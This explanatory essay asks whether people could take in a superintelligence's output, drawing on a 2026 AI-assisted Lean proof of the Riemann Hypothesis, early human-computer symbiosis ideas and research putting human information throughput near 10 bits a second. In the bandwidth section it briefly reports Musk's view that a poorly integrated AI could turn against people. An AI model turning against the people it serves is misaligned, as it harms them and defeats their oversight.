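# Can humans assimilate a superintelligence? Human cognition and machine-scale information

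## What it would mean for people to take in a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. To assimilate information is to understand it and be able to act on it, rather than just having access to it. Since 1960 computer scientists, and later science-fiction writers and entrepreneurs, have asked how closely people could connect themselves to machines that think faster or better than they do, and how much of the machines' output they could absorb.

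Suppose that an AI system writes more correct and useful text in one day than a person could read in a lifetime. This amount is realistic. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words, and 300 copies of a model, each writing 100 words a second, would produce about as many in 24 hours. The owner of that text could search it or have another program summarise it. The owner could also follow a recipe in it for a new material and sell the material, or send ten pages to a specialist to check. Almost all of the text would remain unread. People will disagree about whether the owner had "taken it in", mostly because the phrase covers several different achievements.

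### Access, use, checking and understanding

A proof from November 2026 shows that these achievements can occur separately. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the error in their estimate of how many primes lie below any given number. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's model. He published it not as a paper but as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Leo Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. At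 an hour a page, which is not slow for research mathematics, one reader would need 125 years of full-time work to read them.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) counts 175,187 files in the proof. Anyone with enough disk space can download them all the same day.

To use the result, people only need to understand what the theorem states. For decades, number theorists had proved results that began "if the Riemann Hypothesis holds", and Alpöge's proof removes that condition. It also covers a generalized hypothesis about a wider family of functions. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime that is always correct if the generalized hypothesis holds. Programmers can now rely on that guarantee without opening any of the files.

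Programs did nearly all of the checking that mathematicians used to do by reading the argument. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established: that the formal statement in Mathlib is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. Only the match between the formal statement and the hypothesis required mathematical judgement, and the statement is short. One checker checked the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, as Andrew Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two others come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false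 proof. So a few people who had read almost none of the argument could be about as sure of its conclusion as anyone has ever been of a hard theorem.

But the argument was not yet well understood. Alpöge himself released it before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last. Rubinstein produced a 265-page working guide within two days, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Leo Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

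People have usually understood a proof before a computer checked it. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in 1995, and specialists had understood it for three decades before Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes this work, which took 11 days.

A readable account is not enough either, because it may not match what the machine checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Leo Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the Lean proof released with it does not match the written one. Someone who worked through the written proof would have understood an argument that no program had checked.

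Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used the same problem to explain why anyone should want to understand a result that already works. Much of the problem's value lay in the further advances that work on it might lead to. A solution would not transform weather prediction, because computational fluid dynamics is already mature. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. *After Math*, by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. If a solved subject is one where anyone can get the answers and confirm them, mathematics may be heading that way. People might still not know why the answers are right or be able to apply the ideas to a new problem, and assimilation requires both.

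Mathematics is also the easiest kind of work to check, because a theorem has an exact statement and a program can verify the proof line by line. A proposed law or business strategy has no exact standard to check it against, so a person who receives one from a superintelligence may have to understand much of it before they can check it at all.

### Three forms of superintelligence and the limits they strain

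Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book on the subject distinguished three forms, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. The forms matter for assimilation because they strain different human limits.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. People would struggle to keep up with it, because psychologists' measurements show that humans take in and give out information slowly. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human keepers, so that one day for them is about 2,700 years for the mind. A person could have had any of its thoughts, so the only obstacle to following a given piece of its work is lack of time.

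A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it is best at tasks that divide into parallel parts. Its output strains attention and working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. Any one member's work may be easy to follow, but nobody can survey the whole. Human science is arguably like this already. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* argued that the scientific community cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what it produces, and estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that the easy discoveries came first, which would produce the same decline. The estimated decline fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that limits on how much scientists can read hold science back.

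A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at the ones they can. Taking it in would strain the range of concepts a person can form. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, even if run at very high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. If some machine exceeds people as people exceed dogs, longer lives and bigger notebooks would not be enough for people to understand it. Whether human understanding has such a ceiling is disputed, and the analogy by itself does not settle the question, because people have writing and mathematics and dogs do not.

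The Riemann proof takes a long time to read, and its breadth strains any single specialist. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Leo Torres cites, remarked that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. So far, there is less sign that it contains concepts no human could form. People built the areas of mathematics it uses, and a shortened version, lsernau's *grh-lean*, was available on GitHub by 25 November. However, nobody has digested enough of the argument to be certain.

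Bostrom held that each of the three forms could in time produce the others, so all three could eventually bring about the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly. For example, a system that writes faster than anyone can read could go on to design one whose thoughts nobody can follow.

### From symbiosis to bandwidth

People have hoped to couple humans with computers for almost as long as computers have existed. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results while machines did the routine work in between. J. C. R. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting data from six experiments so that he could compare them, because they had defined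 the same measure in different ways. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

Licklider was his own only subject and said that the sample was inadequate. Based on his record, he expected the machine to take over the 85 percent of his thinking time that he spent getting into a position to think. A superintelligence could do that and more, leaving the person only the remaining 15 percent. Nothing in Licklider's notes suggests that this part would stay quick when the results came from a mind much better than his own. He called humans "noisy, narrow-band devices" and conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. Before that, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. One study group's forecast would have left about 15 years for this partnership, though Licklider thought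 the number might be 10 or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from the same limit. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) observes that people take in the world through limited senses and act on it through limited motor channels. Engelbart argued that the mind moves by small steps, and that people solve large problems because artifacts, language, methods and training break those problems into steps of the right size. He did not propose to widen the channels themselves. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) wanted people to comprehend complex situations faster and better, as well as to solve problems. The Riemann proof is a hard case for this approach. A Lean proof already consists of steps small enough to check one at a time, but a reader still gets lost in 17 million lines of them. Small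 steps help only if someone has also arranged them so that a person can see where they lead.

By 1993 the aim had grown to superhuman intelligence. Vinge expected machines to reach it between 2005 and 2030, but he also described a second route, which he called intelligence amplification, in which people would use networks and interfaces so intimate that they would themselves count as superhuman. He thought this route was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. He also held that every improvement in people's ability to reach information and pass it on is, in some sense, an increase in intelligence. That is a much stronger claim than Engelbart's, since it counts what may be only better access as intelligence. Vinge had hoped to find this route safer than he did. He noted that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite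 and would bring their evolved taste for deadly competition with them.

Elon Musk turned the idea into an argument about bandwidth, which the writer Tim Urban presented in a 2017 essay on Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. People send information out very slowly, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. Musk argued that this slow link weakens integration, leaving the AI more separate and so more likely to turn against people. Integration here means coupling a person and an AI system so closely that they work as one thinking system. In the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that merging with machines was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence, as Émile Torres (2026) recounts in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. Licklider had wanted the partnership for the discoveries it would yield, whereas Musk and Altman saw it as a means of survival.

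AI systems in late 2026 are strong enough to call Licklider's interim into question. Leo Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt each. The Riemann proof, by contrast, took months of expert guidance. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

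### Three routes

People who hope to keep up with such machines have three options. One is external, or exogenous, memory, which is information stored outside the brain that a person can consult, from a notebook to an AI system. Accessing it takes almost no effort, but critics object that owning a library does not make someone knowledgeable or intelligent. Another is to work with AI partners, which can search, check and explain on a person's behalf, as the three systems did for Rubinstein's guide. People could then use information and have it checked at the same time, and understand it to the extent that the explanations are faithful and short enough to follow.

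Brain implants are the most radical route. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer, stimulates the brain from a computer, or does both, and the case for integration depends on making that link fast. Vinge guessed that a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, though he warned that adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would be far harder than tapping one of them. At that rate, and at 50 characters a line, the whole Riemann proof would take about two hours to transmit. The recipient would then have 17 million lines of Lean in their visual system, but would still need to work out why the theorem is true.

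## How fast a person takes in and gives out information

Vinge hoped to send a million bits a second into the optic nerve. A healthy optic nerve can carry up to about a hundred times as much, but researchers estimate that people use only between 5 and 50 bits a second while they type, read, memorise or play games. Anyone who hopes to absorb the output of a superintelligence has to take that range into account, but it is easy to misread without knowing what the researchers counted.

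### Entropy and the typist

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question splits the remaining possibilities in half, so twenty good questions can pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely, so picking one thing from a million takes about 20 bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at Caltech, use the game in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to make a first estimate of the speed of thought. If good guessers usually win, the thinker must be choosing from about a million things. The thinker makes that choice in a few seconds, which is a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

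Usually some answers are likelier than others. The guesser should then try to halve the probability with each question, as Plus' *Text, Bytes and Videotape* explains, and not the number of candidates. Suppose the thinker picks a dog half the time, a cat a quarter of the time, and a horse or a newt an eighth of the time each. Someone who asks about the dog, then the cat, then the horse will need one question in half the games, two in a quarter of them and three in the rest, which averages 1.75. Four equally likely animals would take two questions every time. This average is the entropy of the choice, the measure of uncertainty on which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory. For options with probabilities p, the formula is

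H = −Σ p log₂ p

Uneven odds lower the entropy, and a choice that an observer can predict with certainty has none.

Zheng and Meister's main example is an advanced typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. With 26 letters to choose from, it is tempting to credit each keystroke with log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But English is much too predictable for that, and a reader who has got as far as "the next let" can supply the remaining letters. Shannon's work on printed English puts its entropy at only about 1 bit per character. So the typist's rate is

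2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. The typist in the example is also unusually fast. Researchers in Finland analysed the keystrokes of 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). The same arithmetic gives a rate of a little over 4 bits a second for the average volunteer.

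The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the manuscript. It measures behavioural throughput, the rate at which a person's choices affect the outcome of a task. Zheng and Meister write this as I = H(A) − H(A|C), where A is what the person does in a given second and C is the context, including the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A) is the total variety in the person's actions. H(A|C) is the part of that variety that someone who knows the context still couldn't predict, and they subtract it as noise. H(A|C) is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes, because anyone with the manuscript could predict the next key.

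### What people achieve in different tasks

Zheng and Meister applied this reasoning to measurements from most of a century of psychology, and to some from competitive games.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times with 2 to 10 lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
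| Moving the arm quickly between targets | Best laboratory performance | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Letters covered per glance | 28–45 |
| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
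| Recognising drawn objects | Half-second displays | 30–50 |

The card figure comes from the number of possible orders of a pack, 52!, which is about 2²²⁶. Card memorisers start to recall the cards five minutes after first seeing them, while the blindfolded cube solver has to remember the cube for only about ten seconds. The card memoriser still takes in information faster, so having to remember it for longer does not seem to slow its intake.

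The highest figure in the table is about ten times the lowest, and "10 bits a second" is a round number for the middle of the range. Zheng and Meister say many of their estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two, and at least one looks further off. They list Tetris at about 7 bits a second, but they also say that a piece can be placed in up to 36 ways and that the best players place three or four pieces a second, which would make the upper bound 15 to 21 bits a second.

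The reading figure is probably too high for careful reading. It assumes that each glance lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people read non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the rate is about 20 bits a second. Speed readers reach 700 words a minute but understand less of what they read.

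The figure for objects applies to a very short burst. In a 1956 experiment, fifty people saw sixteen line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one, most recognised two, and only one person ever recognised three. Two names from a thousand common nouns carry 20 bits, so recognising two objects in half a second gives a rate of 40 bits a second.

### Why listening scores 13 and speech 39

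The estimate for listening is a third of the estimate for speaking because the researchers accounted for predictability differently. The 39 bits a second for speech is the syllable rate multiplied by the information in each syllable. The product is about the same in all 17 languages because the faster ones carry less information per syllable. But this calculation leaves out much of the redundancy in language, which often lets a listener who has followed a conversation guess the next word. For listening, Zheng and Meister use a comfortable narration pace of 160 words a minute and again allow 1 bit per character, which already reflects how well context predicts English.

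Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured the effect of context directly by using a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given roughly the previous half minute of talk. They give the example of "protein", which is rare in general but hardly surprising in a sentence about why people should eat more fish. Across nearly 55,000 stretches of recorded English conversation, speech averaged 4.04 bits a word, or 13.2 bits a second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit. The close match with Zheng and Meister's figure is partly coincidental, since people in conversation talk faster than narrators and convey less information per word, but both estimates for ordinary listening are well below 39 bits a second.

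Bergey and DeDeo also found that speakers slow down for surprising words and tend to pause or say "um" before them, as one would expect if people can handle only so many bits a second. Such a limit would make it hard to follow a much better mind, because unfamiliar ideas are harder to predict than small talk. Each word of the explanation then carries more information, so the reader or listener has to go more slowly.

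### From a gigabit to ten bits

The senses deliver far more than 10 bits a second. Cones, the eye cells that people mostly rely on for everyday vision, respond to light by changing their voltage. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cone can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and can change about 20 times a second, so its capacity is 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits a second. One eye has 6 million cones, so together they could transmit 1.6 gigabits a second. Rounding this to 1 gigabit a second and dividing by 10 bits a second gives 100 million, which Zheng and Meister call the sifting number.

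The ratio of input to output depends on where one measures the input. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each carrying at most 50 signals a second at 2 bits a signal, for a total of 100 megabits a second. The retina must therefore compress the cones' output at least tenfold before sending it on. Xie and Alanwar report another estimate, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, of about 10 megabits a second, which lowers the ratio to a million. Some of the cones' gigabit a second is spare capacity, because ordinary scenes rarely change as fast or as widely as the cones can follow.

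Even so, most of what reaches the eye never affects what the person does. While the typist copies the manuscript, light from the desk and the wall also falls on the retina, but it doesn't change the text. Having this extra information available is still useful. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer. With each glance, the driver uses a different few bits of the incoming information, and can quickly change which ones.

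A common hope is that AI systems could get more across to people by using diagrams. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for collaboration between people and AI agents, claims that a well-designed diagram conveys orders of magnitude more bits per second than the same content in prose. It bases this on the eye's capacity for parallel processing, which it acknowledges is poorly characterised. A diagram does put more in front of the eye, but viewers may not take it all in. People in the 1956 experiment had sixteen drawings in front of them and usually took in two. A good diagram probably helps mainly by letting viewers find the part they need without reading through everything else.

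### How much a person can learn in a lifetime

Zheng and Meister also use the rate to estimate how much a person could ever learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Real learners will fall well short of this, because they sleep, forget, and normally reach that pace only in skilled work or competition. But people have exceeded 10 bits a second. The total would be 7 gigabytes at the card champion's rate and about 18 at the top reading rate.

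The estimate would also be too low if people absorbed a lot without noticing. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that the kittens saw edges tilted within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match, but the narrowing from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good answer to the idea that every image leaves a rich trace, but it covers only one simple statistic and does not limit what a visual system might learn about faces or objects over many years. Zheng and Meister accept that some unconscious route is possible in principle but say that nobody has made a convincing proposal for one.

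The brain does not seem to lack storage. With about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and around 5 bits for the strength of each, its capacity would be roughly 50 terabytes. That is an upper limit, and the brain may use its storage inefficiently. But it is some 10,000 times the 5 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister estimate for a century of learning plus a generous allowance for the genome. If they are even roughly right, people are limited by how fast they can take in information, and extra storage in the brain would do little to help.

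Someone who read at 238 words a minute for all sixteen waking hours of every day, for 80 years, would get through about 6.7 billion words, or 40 gigabytes of plain text at six bytes a word. Figures from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by Xie and Alanwar, imply that the largest training sets for language models contain about 20,000 gigabytes of text. That is about 500 times as much, although the ratio could be off by a factor of two depending on how bytes are counted, and newer models may have trained on more. Actual people take in much less than this reader, meeting somewhere between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20.

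LeCun argued that children get more data than language models do. He estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the largest text training sets contain. At 10 bits a second, the child's waking hours come to about 100 megabytes. The figures differ by a factor of ten million because the first counts what reaches the eye and the second counts what a person could pick out and use, which is much more relevant to assimilation.

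### Does the measure leave out most of what people do?

In a published comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movements such as standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. They argue that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting movement control would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

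It is hard to say how much higher. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, sampled ten times a second. Angle writes for Paradromics, a company that makes high-data-rate implants. His calculation has the same flaw as crediting a typist with 4.7 bits a key. Joints move together, and a knee's position depends mostly on where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the true entropy must be lower.

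Recordings from animals support the objection but don't settle the number. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* describes two monkeys that pushed on a fixed handle to steer an icon on a screen. Even for this simple push, activity in their motor cortex was high-dimensional, meaning that it takes many independent patterns to describe, while the neurons that drove the muscles behaved simply. But the number of dimensions is not a rate in bits per second. There is hardly any data on the throughput of whole animals. Zheng and Meister found no measurement of a fly's total throughput, and calculated 0.62 bits a second from published recordings of a tethered fly trying to turn. A single neuron in a fly's visual system carries information about the same kind of motion at about a hundred times that rate. However, a tethered fly can show only a small part of what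 it does in free flight.

Both sides could be right. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a person turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Deciding on the turn takes a few bits. The solver must then position the fingers, steady the grip and correct by touch, quickly and precisely, but this adds nothing to the count because it serves a decision already made. Sauerbrei agrees with Zheng and Meister about conscious tasks and calls their argument "pretty airtight". Studying a proof is a conscious task, so the objection gives little reason to think a person could understand one faster.

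People can try to put the brain's other machinery to work on abstract material. Memory champions do something like this when they turn a list of digits into a navigation problem. They imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route. This method lets them memorise far more than untrained people, but they still memorise at only 5 to 18 bits a second.

### Who decides what counts?

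Measuring the movement of a scratching hand in microns instead of centimetres would give a much higher entropy. Zheng and Meister therefore fix a task and count only the information that matters to it. For a typist, it doesn't matter whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds. But the timing and force of each keystroke are part of a pianist's music, so ten keystrokes a second should carry more information at a piano than in typing. The figure of 39 bits a second for speech also leaves out tone of voice, which is irrelevant to a transcript but helps a listener judge whether the speaker is angry.

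The task can also limit the rate. Angle imagines a fairground game in which players throw a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture yields at most one bit, however fast they play. So a score on any one task shows only that people can go at least that fast. The claim that there is a ceiling is based on the variety of tasks researchers have tried, none of which takes people far beyond 50 bits a second, and one well-documented task at 1,000 bits a second would refute it.

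Photographic memory is the usual candidate for unusually fast intake of information. In 1970 two psychologists reported that a person could combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days, which would have required taking in about 100 bits a second. Nobody has published a supporting result since, and people with such a gift should be winning memory competitions. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly drew 1,000 buildings after a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in only 4 bits a second.

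Many people will still feel that they see and think much more than this. Zheng and Meister attribute the feeling to an illusion called subjective inflation. A whole scene looks sharp because each part becomes sharp as soon as one looks at it. Readers can test this by fixing their gaze on one letter of this line and trying to make out the words at either end. It is less certain that thought is also slower than it feels. Every measurement in the survey ends with a person doing something, and Jiang points out that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without ever reaching behaviour. The cube solver's inspection phase comes closest to measuring intake without movement, but the researchers know what the solver took in only because the solver then solved the cube.

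### What bits do not measure

Bits measure how far an answer narrows down the possibilities, not how much is at stake. Hamlet spends an entire soliloquy on a choice between two options, as Angle notes. A mathematician who is 90 percent sure that a famous conjecture is true gains only about 0.15 bits on learning that it is, however much depends on it. A page of random digits contains nothing to understand, yet it has more information per character than any theorem.

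The amount of information in a sentence is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is to process. Bergey and DeDeo compare "John threw out the trash" with "John threw the trash out". If the two are equally probable, they carry the same information, but people find the first easier to process because the related words are closer together. Similarly, a well-organised proof could be easier to follow than a poorly organised one of the same length.

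People may be able to assimilate more than the raw rates suggest, because a short sentence can call up a large body of knowledge the listener already has. Jiang argues that ordinary conversation works this way, with each remark making a small update to a large shared background. An expert who hears "it's the same trick as last time" may grasp a whole argument from a few bits. Someone without the background has to acquire it first, at the usual rate.

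### One thing at a time

The limit does not seem to be the eyes or the fingers. In the blindfolded Rubik's cube record that Zheng and Meister analyse, the solver spent 5.5 seconds looking and a little over 7 moving. If slow hands were the main obstacle, moving should have taken much longer than looking. People also process information at similar rates whether they use their hands, their voices or memory alone.

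People do all these tasks one step at a time. When two tasks arrive together, the second has to wait until the person has dealt with the first, a delay that psychologists call the psychological refractory period. In a noisy room, people can follow any one conversation but not several at once, although all of them reach the ear. Brain recordings suggest that the brain selects one speaker before it divides the sound into words. Chess grandmasters examine lines of play one at a time, even though they would gain a great deal by examining several at once.

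Even a simple choice takes longer when there are more options. In the lamp experiments, reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling, which is one more bit, added about the same amount of time. At 5 bits a second, that is a fifth of a second. A faster display would not shorten this delay much. Zheng and Meister expect that a direct link to the brain would not help much either, and predict that it would carry no more information than a telephone does.

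Nobody knows why thought is serial. Textbooks often say that tasks compete for a limited neural resource, but Meister told The Transmitter that there is "just no good proposal" for what the resource is. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely explanation. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, the same rate as a whole person. Simulated circuits of 2,000 neurons can make the simple decisions that psychologists test in monkeys. A fruit fly has enough neurons to fly, court and fight, and the human prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and control behaviour, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

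Evolution may partly explain the limit on the pace of thought. The earliest nervous systems probably steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal that can be in only one place has only one such decision to make at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that abstract thought inherited this design. They also suspect that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve to switch the brain rapidly between small tasks, though that would not explain why the brain has to do them one at a time. Jiang adds that brain rhythms have kept much the same timing in mammals whose br ​ains differ thousands of times in volume, perhaps because their muscles work at similar speeds. On that view, the pace of thought is tied to the pace of the body, and a much faster mind would have to be organised differently throughout. No experiment has yet singled out one of these hypotheses. Until researchers know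 what the limit consists of, they cannot say whether training or an implant could raise it.

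## External memory and the objection that it is only a library

A person who can take in at most a few dozen bits a second can still have an external memory of any size, because they only have to read the parts they need, when they need them. The whole Riemann proof fits on a disk, and someone who wants one line of it has to read only that line. Critics reply that a library offers the same convenience, and that access to a library doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

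### The objection step by step

The library objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Stored information does nothing until someone retrieves it.
2. Retrieving the right item takes a good question.
3. Asking a good question takes knowledge that is already in the asker's head.
4. So a larger store leaves its owner's intelligence unchanged.

This conclusion already appears in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where a king rejects the gift of writing because readers will seem to know everything while having learned nothing. The Marginalian's *“Tip-of-the-Tongue Syndrome,” Transactive Memory* reviews a book in which the technology writer Clive Thompson calls the king's prediction half right. Few people now recite long texts from memory, but readers can connect many more ideas than one person could remember.

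Hirsch (2000) gives the closest published statement of the premises, in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?* E. D. Hirsch, whose foundation supports hundreds of American schools with a fact-heavy curriculum, rejected the idea that pupils need not learn what they can look up, arguing that "it takes knowledge to gain knowledge". *Memory Is Not Search*, a 2026 position paper from the start-up Engramme, makes the same point about software. Users must already know something about what they are looking for to write an effective query, which the paper calls a bootstrapping problem. Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, apply the argument to chatbots. They hold that people who see no reason to build up knowledge, because an AI can answer instantly, mistake access for ability.

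Hirsch's best evidence comes from the psychologists George Miller and Patricia Gildea, who had children look up unfamiliar words in a dictionary and then use them. The children wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup", having read that to stimulate is to stir up. By the time they had found an entry and worked out its meaning, they had usually forgotten the passage where they had seen the word. Hirsch also cites research which found that experts learn more from looking something up than novices do, and learn it faster, although novices have more to learn. For example, an encyclopedia entry that defines planets by contrast with comets and asteroids is useful to someone who is unsure about asteroids, but will confuse someone who doesn't know that the sun is a star.

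Hirsch was arguing for his own curriculum and reported these studies second-hand. The dictionary result is also stronger evidence against dictionaries than against external memory in general, because a dictionary gives the same entry whatever the child is trying to write. An AI system can take the child's sentence into account and explain why soup doesn't fit.

### How much a question has to contain

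A good question can be very short. Picking one book out of ten million takes log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23 bits, and picking one line out of the 17 million in the Riemann proof takes 24. At 10 bits a second, a person could specify either in under three seconds. So good questions are hard to ask because it is difficult to know which line one needs, not because behavioural throughput is limited.

In an extreme case, specifying which book you want takes as much information as the book contains. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line, in an alphabet of 25 symbols. It contains a correct proof of every theorem that can be proved in that length, along with countless proofs with an error on the last page. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, so picking one out takes 1,312,000 × log₂ 25, or about 6 million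 bits. Anyone who could supply those bits could have written the book. *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* discusses the suggestion that language models are enormous look-up tables resembling this library. It questions whether critics can still dismiss the models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat language without understanding it, if the tables hold millions of entries that a system can reshuffle and combine.

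Real libraries are useful because somebody has already left out the nonsense. The reader doesn't have to repeat that selection, and can use 23 bits to obtain a book containing a million. The library objection is weak here because its premises imply that a person needs some knowledge to get anything out of a store, but not that they get out only as much as they put in. Someone who knows a little more than the minimum may gain a great deal from a larger store.

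### What a memory in the head does that a shelf cannot

Whatever a person looks up has to go through working memory, which is tiny. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) reviewed the evidence and put the limit at about four chunks. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives a range of three to seven. A chunk is a familiar pattern that working memory treats as a single item. The word "planet" is one chunk to a reader of English but six letters to a child learning the alphabet.

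Chess shows how much a chunk can hold. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Their master correctly placed about 16 pieces at the first attempt, and their beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later researchers found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards. The master therefore relied on knowing thousands of common arrangements rather than on an unusually large working memory. Each of the few items he held in mind stood for several pieces.

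*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who began with an ordinary memory span of seven digits. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat a list of about 80 random digits after hearing it once. He was a keen long-distance runner and had learned to hear digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then grouped the times into larger sets. When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, he could recall only about six.

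This training raised the amount he could remember from about 23 bits to about 265, but he took in information at the same rate throughout. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the experimenters read out one a second, so he took in 3.3 bits a second on both the first day and the last. Because the experimenters set the pace, the result leaves open whether he could have gone faster.

A book of athletics records beside him would not have replaced his own knowledge of running times. He had about a second for each digit. To find the right page, he would also have had to recognize that 3, 4, 9 and 2 looked like a time for the mile, which is what he would have needed the book for. In this case, the premise that asking a question requires prior knowledge holds in full.

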